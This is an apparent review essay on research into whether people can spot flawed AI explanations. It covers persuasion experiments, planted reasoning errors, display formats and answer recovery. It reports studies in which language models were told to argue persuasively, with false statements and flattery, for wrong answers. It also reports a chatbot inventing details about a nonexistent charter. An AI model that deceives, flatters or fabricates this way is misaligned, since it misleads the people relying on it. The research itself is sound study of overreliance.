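In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators from the researchers' own group assessed answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. They tended to give credit for length, formal structure and the number of references, whatever the quality of the content. One evaluator complained that a response was too brief to be fully justified, although the researchers considered it clear and complete.

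In the last round, the questions contained false assumptions. One was about changes made by a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported a problem. They were academics who worked on communication technology and knew the purpose of the study, so one might have expected them to be unusually alert.

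This study is useful mainly for its examples. It cannot show how strongly references affect belief, because it had three evaluators, all colleagues of the people who interpreted their comments, and did not test the same answer with different numbers of references.

The Theta experiment gives a better idea of the effect of unopened links, which seems to be small. When participants had links but opened none, they accepted about 76% of the wrong answers, compared with about 80% when there were no links. But they rated the justification higher when Theta supplied sources, with the average rising from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 for wrong answers without an explanation. Invented references might do more harm than real ones, because a reader who opens a real one has a chance of being corrected.

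### Advisers with a wrong answer to defend

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations that respond to the reader's objections. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

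In most conditions, the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so the results show how well a model can defend a wrong answer when told to, not how often people believe an assistant's unintentional mistakes.

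The third experiment is the hardest test for the adviser. In the first four discussions, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one, and half of the participants learned after each discussion which answer was correct. In the fifth, every adviser argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Some participants had no discussion and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct.

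The table gives the share of people who gave up their right answer on the fifth question.

| The adviser's record on the first four questions | After a discussion | After a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, without feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, without feedback | 48% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned whom to trust. They followed the adviser with the good record 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That 10-point difference is well within chance for groups of this size (roughly 50 people), so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser. Without feedback, four discussions with an adviser that was always wrong did not make people detectably less likely to follow it in the fifth.

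All four percentages, including the 67%, are error rates. People who had learned that their adviser was reliable were much more likely to give up a right answer because of its bad argument than people who had learned nothing about it. Feedback improved their calibration but did not teach them to recognize a bad argument.

People who were unsure of their own answers followed the adviser even more readily. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the last question was one the participant had little confidence in answering, and the adviser was right about it half of the time. Participants switched to the adviser's answer in 89% of cases if the adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions and in 90% if it had been right on all of them.

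Yet these participants had noticed some of the errors. When asked how often the adviser had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong and 3.0 to the one that had always been right. They still followed the bad adviser just as often as the good one. Readers can therefore notice some of the flaws in an explanation without becoming less likely to accept the next answer.

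### The limited advantage of arguing for the truth

If false explanations contain flaws and readers notice them, a model adviser should be more persuasive when it argues for a right answer. To test this, Jones and colleagues combined discussions from all four experiments, using only those where the adviser disagreed with the participant and its record could not have revealed whether it was right. People switched to the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

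So discrimination was only 10 points, close to the 14 points that Berger and colleagues found for people advised by various other AI systems, few of which could produce arguments.

The advantage depended on how sure people were of their own answers. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Almost all of this difference came from people who had been right to begin with. The chance that a language model could talk them into a wrong answer was 82% at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who had been wrong, the confident were persuaded nearly as often as the unconfident.

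This is of limited help to someone who asks a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer. Readers' own confidence is also an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The first premise of the argument for trusting an explanation that looks sound is that wrong answers come with flawed explanations. That was clearly true here. The researchers used another language model to classify the discussions, after checking its classifications against their own. It flagged false statements in 94% of the discussions in which a model argued for a wrong answer, and in 7% of those in which a model argued for a right one. A reader who rejected an answer whenever the discussion contained a false statement would have had a discrimination of 87 points. The participants used little of this difference, and their discrimination was 10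 points.

But the first premise may hold less well for ordinary mistakes. Models in these experiments often had to defend answers they would not have given if simply asked, and some of these answers were very hard to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the participant has to say on which day it will be half as big as on day 10. The right answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it admitted the error in 54% of the discussions.

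An assistant that makes a mistake in normal use is usually giving the answer its model favours, so its explanation may seem less forced. Results from the fourth experiment, in which some of the advisers were people, support this. On the last question, human advisers who had to argue against their own original answer succeeded 74% of the time when their assigned answer was right and 26% when it was wrong. For those who argued for their own original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. People's sincere mistakes were apparently much harder to recognize than their deliberate falsehoods. If the same is true of language models, experiments that assign a wrong answer make errors look easier to detect than they are. This applies to the Theta experiment, and to the after-the-fact explanations in the exam-problem experiment when the explaining model would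 have given a different answer.

### Does the explanation persuade, or just the advice?

Many people would accept a wrong answer from a language model even without an explanation. Participants in the Theta experiment accepted 78.2% of wrong answers shown alone and 82.8% of those shown with an explanation, so the explanations can account for only a small part of the acceptance. Many participants probably held the wrong belief already, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The researchers did not ask for participants' own answers first, so the results don't show how often Theta changed their minds.

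The one-line hints in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues separate advice from argument more cleanly, because every participant started with the right answer. Averaged over all conditions, 17% gave it up after a hint and 42% after a discussion. Something in the discussion caused the 25-point difference, but not necessarily the explanation, because the models also answered objections and flattered people. Flattery was one of the few tactics associated with success after the researchers controlled for the others, although the models may have flattered people who were already changing their minds. A condition in which participants read a single written explanation would have helped to settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

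Feedback seems to affect how people treat advice in general. People who received only hints also learned to ignore an adviser that was always wrong, but only when they got feedback. They had no arguments to assess, so they must have relied on the adviser's record alone.

It is unclear whether explanations caused the over-reliance that Si and colleagues found. Their readers saw the model's verdict and explanation together, so the comparison with search results cannot separate the effects of the two. The findings on length and contradictions do concern explanations, because a bare answer has neither.

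In the third experiment, discussions were the only condition in which people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also made people more likely to accept wrong answers than hints did. In discussions without feedback, models persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them on the first four questions when arguing for the right answer, and 48% when arguing for the wrong one. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so people were no more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones.

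## Which mistakes in an explanation readers notice

When models argued for a wrong answer in the adviser experiments, nearly every discussion contained a false statement, but the models still persuaded most of the people who had disagreed. Checking those statements might have taken as much work as answering the question. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to take an AI system's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice, and that it matters little whether the explanation describes how the system works.

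In their example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only this answer must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding a path.

A path that reaches the maze's exit without crossing a wall proves that the AI is right, but a path that crosses a wall shows only that this explanation fails, because the maze may have another way out. Similarly, a reader who finds a mistake in a model's working learns that the working does not support the answer, but the answer may still be right.

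Fok and Weld compared their claim with 29 results from earlier experiments. They noted whether each explanation allowed verification and whether people with the AI's help did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. This clearly happened in all five cases where they considered verification possible, one of which is the 2020 experiment with Wikipedia passages. It clearly happened in none of the other 24. (In three of those, people with help did beat both, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.)

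This remarkably clean split calls for some caution. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allow verification, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they count written arguments about logic questions as unverifiable but written arguments about quiz questions as verifiable. Beating both the people and the AI is also a demanding standard. With a model that is right 90% of the time, even the trace readers in the exam-problem experiment would not meet it.

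### When people bother to check

People may not check an AI's answer even when its explanation makes checking possible. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice between solving the problem oneself, checking the AI's answer and accepting it. Accepting takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake. In their account, people will check if checking is much easier than solving the problem and if they care enough about being right.

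Many earlier experiments did not meet the first condition. For instance, a person checking the explanation of an answer about a passage may have to read about as much as they would to answer the question themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with mazes and a simulated AI, with 731 people in total. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow or when they were paid more for correct answers. The last experiment measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more in harder mazes and valued easy explanations more than difficult ones.

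These results show that people do not accept wrong answers just because an explanation comes with them. But a path through a maze is close to an ideal explanation, because following it takes no special knowledge and a wall is hard to miss. Written explanations can go wrong in many ways, some much harder to see. People also sometimes skip even easy checks. In the Theta experiment, they accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves within a single paragraph.

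### Why experimenters plant errors

To find out which mistakes readers notice, researchers need explanations whose mistakes they already know. Mistakes that models make on their own are hard to use because people must first find them. *When the Chain Breaks* used a pool of ten annotators to label 1,171 checkable sentences in just 13 long traces, and the annotators had to discuss the sentences they disagreed about.

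An easier method is to change one step in a sound explanation. Researchers then know where the mistake is and what kind it is, so they can ask readers to point to it. They can show the unchanged version to measure false alarms. They can also plant different kinds of mistake in similar explanations and compare how often readers notice each kind.

Mistakes that models make on their own often spread to later steps, and models sometimes correct them, so a long trace can contain errors that don't affect the answer. Some of these flaws span several steps. In one trace from *When the Chain Breaks*, DeepSeek-R1 had to find how often a New York Yankees player batted in the 1977 season. The early steps give statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps treat the same statistics as established facts, although nothing in between has confirmed them. Researchers cannot easily reproduce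 such flaws by changing a single step.

An explanation with a planted error can also lead to a correct answer. The experiments below therefore mostly measure whether people notice bad reasoning, which is only part of deciding whether to believe an answer.

### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral scenario each, presented as a picture and a short description. A model's step-by-step explanation followed, with its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The scenarios came from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. For every scenario, the researchers prepared one verdict that matched the label and one that did not. Here, "right" means that a verdict matches the benchmark's label and "wrong" means that it doesn't, since there is no independent way to establish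 the moral truth.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, wrote the explanations. Another model and two human annotators checked them for flaws, and the researchers replaced any that failed. They left some of the sound explanations unchanged and planted one of three errors in the others:

- **Omission:** they removed a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** they reversed the claim in one step so that it conflicted with another.
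- **Invented detail:** they added something plausible that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, both from 1 to 7. The table shows how many reported an error.

| Explanation | All verdicts | Increase over sound explanations | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
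|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 24 points | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 54 points | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51 points | 51% | 78% |

When nobody had planted an error, 15.5% of people still reported one, so the increase over that rate is the better measure of what readers noticed. By this measure, omissions were less than half as noticeable as contradictions or invented details.

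Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to think of what should have been there. They may also supply the step themselves without realizing it. People often leave obvious premises unstated, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, which is not necessarily a mistake. Even the annotators who checked the sound explanations disagreed mainly about possible omissions.

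Park and colleagues also looked for the same flaws in explanations that six models wrote without any planted errors. Omissions were the most common type, reported as roughly 56–68% of the "profiled chains". This is probably their share of the flaws rather than of the explanations, since a separate check found errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations. GPT-5.2 also classified the flaws, though human annotators agreed with it 92% of the time on the sample they checked.

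Omitted steps are the most common flaw in explanations and the one readers miss most often. However, an omission is weaker evidence against an answer than a contradiction is, because explanations of right answers also leave out steps. A reader who distrusted every explanation with a gap would reject many right answers.

### False alarms make a detected flaw less informative

The rough arithmetic at the start suggested that a reader who misses most flaws can still learn a lot from finding one. It assumed no false alarms, but Park and colleagues' participants saw flaws where there were none.

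Suppose again that a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. For simplicity, assume that every right answer has a sound explanation and every wrong answer has an explanation with an omission. At the overall rates in the table, readers would report errors in about 39 explanations of wrong answers and 140 explanations of right ones, so 22% of the answers they flagged would be wrong. If the explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions instead, 33% of the flagged answers would be wrong. The share was 74% in the earlier example, which had no imagined flaws.

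Readers who already have a good idea of the right answer would do better than this. When the verdict was right, the false alarm rate was only 4%. But these readers need an explanation less, and the overall rate seems a fairer guess for people with no view of their own.

### Disagreement makes people more suspicious, but not more perceptive

People reported errors more often when the verdict was wrong, even if the explanation had no errors. Their ability to distinguish flawed explanations from sound ones hardly changed. A contradiction raised the share of people who reported an error by 51 percentage points when the verdict was right and by 55 when it was wrong. The increases were 47 and 51 points for invented details, and 27 and 21 for omissions. Measured by d′, people distinguished flawed explanations from sound ones less well when the verdict was wrong.

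Some of the false alarms with wrong verdicts may have been partly justified. The sound explanations had no missing steps, contradictions or invented details, but a moral argument can avoid all three and still give too much weight to a minor consideration. A participant who noticed this would have had good reason to report an error. Outside mathematics, the argument for trusting explanations that look sound doesn't rule out this kind of mistake.

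Participants tended to reject wrong verdicts even when the explanation was sound. With sound explanations, their average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 for right verdicts and 2.5 for wrong ones. Contradictions lowered agreement with right verdicts to 4.6 but left agreement with wrong verdicts at about 2.5. Invented details lowered the two averages to 4.7 and 2.1. So flaws in the reasoning mostly lowered agreement with right verdicts. People who can judge the answer themselves may gain little from noticing errors in the explanation.

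Park and colleagues emphasize that people who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors. The correlation with error reports was −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. The researchers say their results do not show that agreement makes people stop looking for errors. Part of the correlation between agreement and error reports comes from the design of the study. A wrong verdict lowers agreement and raises the number of error reports, so the two would be related even if neither affected the other.

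People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound explanations. Their average trust was 3.1, compared with 3.2 for sound explanations and 2.0 for people who had found the error. Readers who miss an error apparently don't have even a vague feeling that something is wrong.

People missed an omission and also reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases, about twice the rate for the other two kinds of error. The exact figure is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives 42% for right verdicts and 35% for wrong ones, which cannot average 27.5%. But in both sets of figures, this happened much more often with omissions than with the other errors.

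### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how certain the explanations sounded, using words such as "definitely" and "clear" in confident versions and "might" and "perhaps" in hedged ones. The versions were almost the same length. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Confident wording had almost no effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

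Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection, but these rates seem to include sound explanations. The rates average about 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of explanation in the table (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, whether or not there was one. The researchers say the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss more real flaws. But without the false alarm rate for each tone, it is hard to say how much worse people became at telling flawed explanations from sound ones.

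The effect of confident wording matters even if it only made people less strict, because readers will question a confident explanation less often. Models use such wording often. Park and colleagues found expressions of certainty in about 35–50% of the explanations they sampled, and expressions of doubt in 24–48%.

### Models miss omissions too

Six models did the same task as the human participants. They found 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details, but only 30–68% of the omissions.

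The instructions made a large difference to how well a model detected omissions. When it was asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, it found 31% of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of 20%. When it was given definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79%, with the same false alarm rate. When it was told to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Discrimination, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, was therefore 11 points with the general question, 59 with the definitions and 40 with the specific instruction.

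A short list of possible flaws might help human readers in the same way. Park and colleagues did not test this, but they could easily do so with the materials they already have.

### The same reasoning in four displays

If people check explanations when checking is easy, a better display should help them find errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 undergraduates. Each student judged ten solutions to school arithmetic problems and, if they thought a solution was wrong, had to name the step with the error.

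Each student saw one of four displays:

- **Plain text** gave the solution step by step in ordinary sentences.
- **Interactive text** showed one step at a time, beside a summary of the problem. Each quantity had its own colour.
- **Pseudo-code** set out the solution like a simple computer program, in which the reader could follow each value as it changed.
- **The graph** showed the quantities as boxes, with arrows for the operations that connected them.

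The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to mark the facts, steps and calculations in each solution. They built all four displays from the marked version, so the reasoning was meant to be the same in each.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
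| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column is weaker evidence for the graph than it appears, because nine of the ten solutions were flawed. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, which is better than the average for any display. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted to include nine kinds of error and thought that adding nine sound solutions would tire the students.

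The scores imply that students who read plain text caught between 71% of the flawed solutions, if every student judged the sound solution correctly, and 82%, if none did. Students who saw the graph caught between 84% and 95%. The graph group therefore caught more errors, but they may have done so partly by calling solutions wrong more often. Doing so would barely lower their scores, because there was only one sound solution to reject.

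The second column is better evidence because a student who calls every solution wrong still has to name the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would succeed only about 14–25% of the time. The graph's 19-point advantage over plain text suggests that it helped students find mistakes.

The difference in time is less convincing. None of the comparisons between individual displays showed a statistically significant difference in time. The paper also prints the same overall test result for accuracy, localization and time, so at least two of the three are almost certainly misprints. The comparisons between individual displays do support the advantage of the interactive displays over plain text in accuracy and localization.

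### Nine kinds of arithmetic error

The nine flawed solutions each student saw contained nine different kinds of error. Six were mistakes in calculating, mistakes in counting, mistakes in converting units, and the use of a wrong operation, a wrong formula or a wrong number from the question. The other three were contradictory steps, missing steps and invented information, which roughly match the three kinds Park and colleagues used.

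In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues compare the four displays separately for each kind of error and find no statistically significant difference for any kind. The interactive displays generally scored higher, and the researchers conclude that the benefits of these displays extend across different kinds of error.

That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Each student saw only one example of each kind, so there were about 31 judgments for each combination of error and display. Two displays would have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to stand out clearly from chance. For example, a graph might reveal a wrong operation much better than a missing step, and this experiment could easily have failed to detect that.

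Such differences are plausible. An arrow from the wrong quantity is easy to see in a graph. A missing step may appear as a box with no arrows leading to it, but if the software connects the remaining boxes neatly, the gap may be harder to notice than in text. Park and colleagues' experiment remains the better source on which kinds of error people notice, although it used moral arguments rather than arithmetic.

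### Six ways of writing an explanation

Lim and colleagues changed the writing instead of the display. They instructed GPT-5 to solve the same problems in arithmetic, factual question answering and logic, using six different formats. The formats were a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions with their answers, several solutions with a majority vote, and a solution based on a general template.

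Fifty students took part. To test error detection, each student judged one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. The results for the three most popular formats follow.

| Format | Sound explanations flagged | Flawed explanations flagged | Faulty step identified | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 of 50 |
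| Plan first | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 of 50 |
| Smaller questions | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 of 50 |

(The researchers counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an explanation. The figures for identifying the faulty step leave out the students who gave that answer.)

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plan-first and divided explanations but check plain ones better. The counts support only part of this. Plan-first explanations won by two votes and led to three more false alarms than plain ones, differences small enough that they could easily be chance.

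The difference in localization is harder to dismiss, but it may come more from where the researchers put the errors than from the format. They planted errors in plan-first explanations for only six problems. An error in this format may also appear twice, once in the plan and again when the model carries it out, and a student who picked the second place would count as wrong. Students located errors nearly as well in the format with smaller questions as in plain text, so dividing an explanation into parts does not seem to be a problem in itself.

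Students flagged 92% to 96% of the flawed explanations in every format, far more than in the other experiments. The experiment's design probably helped them, because a student who has read a sound solution to a problem can spot an error in the next version by noticing that a number or a fact has changed. Ordinary readers rarely have a sound version for comparison.

Students who correctly identified the step containing the mistake also chose a description of the mistake from a list. Across all six formats, they chose the right description in only 43 of 109 cases, including none of the 12 for plan-first explanations. Some of the descriptions are hard to tell apart, but the explanations contained only two kinds of planted error, wrong calculations and wrong premises. People can apparently sense that a step is wrong without understanding why, which matters if they want to correct it.

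### Why structure helped in one experiment and not in the other

The most structured display did best in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, while plain text did best in Lim and colleagues'. These results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues changed how the same reasoning looked, whereas Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote.

A graph makes checking easier because the reader can see where each number came from without searching through the text. A plan such as "First find the total cost, then subtract the discount" may help someone follow a solution, but it adds to the reading and contains no calculation to check. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, readers should check more when given a graph and less when given a plan.

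The plain text also differed slightly between the two experiments. Lim and colleagues divided every explanation into steps that students could select, with only about four steps per explanation on average. Students identified the faulty step in 95.5% of the plain explanations they flagged, compared with 66.1% for Zhou and colleagues' plain text. This 29-point difference is larger than any difference between displays in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, so comparing formats across the two studies would be unwise.

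Neither experiment shows what would help readers with the long traces of reasoning models. *When the Chain Breaks* presents a display meant to help. The display divides a trace into sections, draws lines between each step and the steps it depends on, and marks suspected errors in red. Nine experienced users had earlier found such traces long and repetitive, and several could not connect conclusions with premises when the model had gone back to correct itself.

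Sixteen people tried the display and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. This is encouraging, but they gave only ratings and comments, not answers that the researchers could score, and Lim and colleagues' results show that people may not check best in the format they prefer. In a test on the 13 annotated traces, the automatic marking found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong, so a reader who trusted the red marks would reject many sound steps.

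### Readers who know there may be an error

Readers in all three experiments with planted errors were probably better at noticing mistakes than readers usually are. The students in two of the experiments could probably have solved the problems themselves, unlike most people in the exam-problem experiment, and the participants in the third could rely on their own moral views.

Park and colleagues also asked everyone to look for errors, using a single yes-or-no question. They argue that this is close to ordinary reading because people don't have to go through the explanation sentence by sentence. But people can still infer from the question that there may be an error, and chatbot users seldom get such a reminder.

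Comparing two experiments gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether readers are asked if an explanation contains errors. Participants in the Theta experiment weren't asked, and they rejected wrong answers only 14 percentage points more often when the explanation contradicted itself. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a contradiction raised the share of people who reported an error by 54 percentage points.

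The two figures measure different things, since a person can notice a contradiction and still believe the answer. The questions and contradictions also differed. A fairer test would give all participants the same explanations, ask half to look for errors, and ask the other half only whether they believe the answer.

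## Whether the right answer can be recovered from the explanation of a wrong one

Answer recovery, which means working out the right answer from a model's explanation of a wrong one, can fail even when the reader detects the error. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, students usually found the faulty step but often could not say what was wrong with it, so they would have little idea how to correct the answer.

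Many experiments cannot separate detecting a wrong answer from recovering the right one. The Theta experiment and the adviser experiments used questions with two options, so anyone who rejected the wrong answer automatically had the right one.

### What readers gain from ruling out one option

On a multiple-choice question, learning that one answer is wrong is already a clue. With two options it settles the matter. With four it leaves three, so a blind guess succeeds one time in three. With k options, the guessing baseline is

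b = 1/(k − 1)

An explanation helps readers recover the right answer only to the extent that they do better than guessing. Suppose readers know that the model's answer is wrong, and the explanation reveals the right answer to them in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, they guess.

| Number of options | Right answers by guessing alone | Right answers with the explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
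| 3 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 4 | 33% | 47% | 13 points |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| No options given | about 0% | about 20% | about 20 points |

The explanations are equally good in every row, but the readers' score ranges from 100% to 20%. If r is the score, the share of cases in which the explanation revealed the answer is

(r − b)/(1 − b)

With four options and a score of 47%, this formula gives 20%, as it should. With two options, it gives zero divided by zero. Questions with two options, which supply much of the evidence, therefore cannot show whether an explanation helps people correct an answer they already know to be wrong.

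Blind guessing is a crude baseline because the remaining options are rarely equally likely. Someone who had narrowed a question down to two options, and then learns that one of them is wrong, can choose the other without the explanation.

Ordinary readers must also notice the error first. In the exam-problem experiment, readers of the full trace rejected 46% of the wrong answers. If every problem had four options and these readers had guessed randomly among the other three after each rejection, they would have found the right answer about 15% of the time. They could have reached at most 46%, if the explanation had revealed the right answer to everyone who rejected the wrong one.

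### What the explanation has to contain

The right answer is easiest to recover when an explanation is correct until its last step. Suppose a teacher opens 12 boxes of 8 pencils and hands out 15 pencils, and a model explains that 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 15 = 71. A reader who redoes the subtraction gets 81. The reader could also recover the answer in the fraction example, but had to redo more of the arithmetic because the mistakes began earlier.

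An explanation can also support a different option from the one the system chose. Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, built a system in which a language model wrote a few words about a question without seeing the options. A simple program then picked the option most similar to those words. For a question about where to find a monkey in the wild, the model wrote "wild woods bush range forest". The options were Thailand, captivity, a barrel, a research laboratory and a zoo. The program did not pick Thailand, but the model's words fit it better than they fit a zoo or a barrel. (The question itself says "in the wild", so many readers would not have needed the model's words.)

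Sometimes an explanation contains the deciding fact, but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. A reader of Theta's explanation about Brazil could find the right answer by dividing one of the two populations by the other, even if the question had asked for Brazil's share without offering any options.

A reader can't recover the right answer from an explanation if every step relies on a misconception. Suppose someone drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h, and a model explains that the average speed is (60 + 40)/2 = 50 km/h. The arithmetic is correct, but the method is wrong because the driver spends more time at the lower speed. The right answer is 48 km/h. Both speeds were already in the question, so the explanation adds only the wrong method. To find the right answer, a reader must already know to divide the total distance by the total time.

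### Hiding the answer

Researchers could test recovery directly by hiding the model's answer, showing one group of readers the question and the explanation, and asking which answer the explanation supports. A second group would answer after seeing only the question. If 50% of the first group and 40% of the second chose the right answer, the explanation would have raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. A third group could see the question with the model's wrong answer crossed out, to measure how much ruling out that answer helps without the explanation.

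Experimenters should also ask readers which answer they believe. A reader may see that an explanation supports one option and still know that another is right.

The main difficulty is that explanations tend to reveal their answers. Deleting "so the answer is 71" from the pencil example doesn't hide the answer if "96 − 15 = 71" remains. Readers asked what the explanation supports may copy 71 without checking the subtraction. An explanation can also reveal its answer more subtly. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) gives the example of a sentence saying that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. A reader can then pick "mexico" from a list that otherwise contains places such as a diner and a kitchen, without knowing the question.

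Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) accounts for it in a related measure, which is how much explanations improve an observer's ability to predict a model's output (simulatability). The observer was another language model, which predicted each output once from the question and explanation together, once from the question alone, and once from the explanation alone.

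If the observer succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate how much adding the explanation to the question improves the observer's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations. The final score is the simple average of the two:

LAS = ½ (gain for non-leaking explanations + gain for leaking explanations)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 50%. The average gain over all 100 explanations is 26 points, but the adjusted score is 12.5 points because it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight.

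The adjustment works less well when nearly all explanations leak. By this test, about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked, and about 97% in another. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage may override the averaging. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half of the score. The automatic observer is also imperfect. When Hase and colleagues did its task themselves, they agreed with it about leakage in 468 of 600 cases.

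Simulatability measures how well an observer can predict the model's answer, even a wrong one, rather than whether the observer can recover the right answer. An explanation that makes a wrong answer easy to predict can score well. To measure recovery, experimenters would have to use only wrong answers and score the observer against the right ones. They would also have to treat leakage of the model's wrong answer, which the observer might copy, differently from leakage of the right answer, which is what the observer needs.

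### What people could recover from older systems

The reading study *Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) came close to the hidden-answer test. It used questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, such as which novel inspired the film in which Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa. One model wrote a short summary of the relevant facts, which served as the explanation, and a second model answered from that summary.

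Crowdworkers saw the question and the summary but not the system's answer. They judged whether the summary contained enough information and wrote their own answer. If a worker's answer was wrong, the researchers counted the summary as insufficient for that worker, even if the worker had judged it sufficient. They then combined the judgments of five workers.

The system got 55 of 200 questions wrong, and the summary was sufficient for 17 of those (31%), compared with 128 of the 145 it got right (88%). The rate for wrong answers was similar for a version that copied whole sentences from the articles (16 of 49, or 33%) and when the researchers paired the summaries with a stronger answering model (18 of 59, or 31%).

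Lucky guesses probably explain few of these successes, because many questions had no list of options. But some questions asked workers to choose between two names, and some workers may have already known the answer. A group that saw only the questions would have shown how often workers could answer correctly without the explanation.

The system's design also made the right answer easier to recover, because the first model had often found the right facts before the second one misread them. This resembles an error in the last step of an otherwise sound derivation. When a model writes an explanation to defend a wrong answer it has already given, the explanation need not include the facts that would refute that answer.

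Inoue and colleagues also examined 30 summaries that the workers had found insufficient. Thirteen did not contain the answer, and another 8 lacked some related information. One question asked which city a band had formed in. The expected answer was Chicago, but the summary gave Wilmette, Illinois, so a reader who trusted it would have named the wrong city.

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to explain why a statement was true and why it was false. GPT-3 then wrote reasons for and against some of its own explanations. A separate program searched for the set of judgments that best fitted these explanations and the relations between them, and used it to decide whether the original statement was true.

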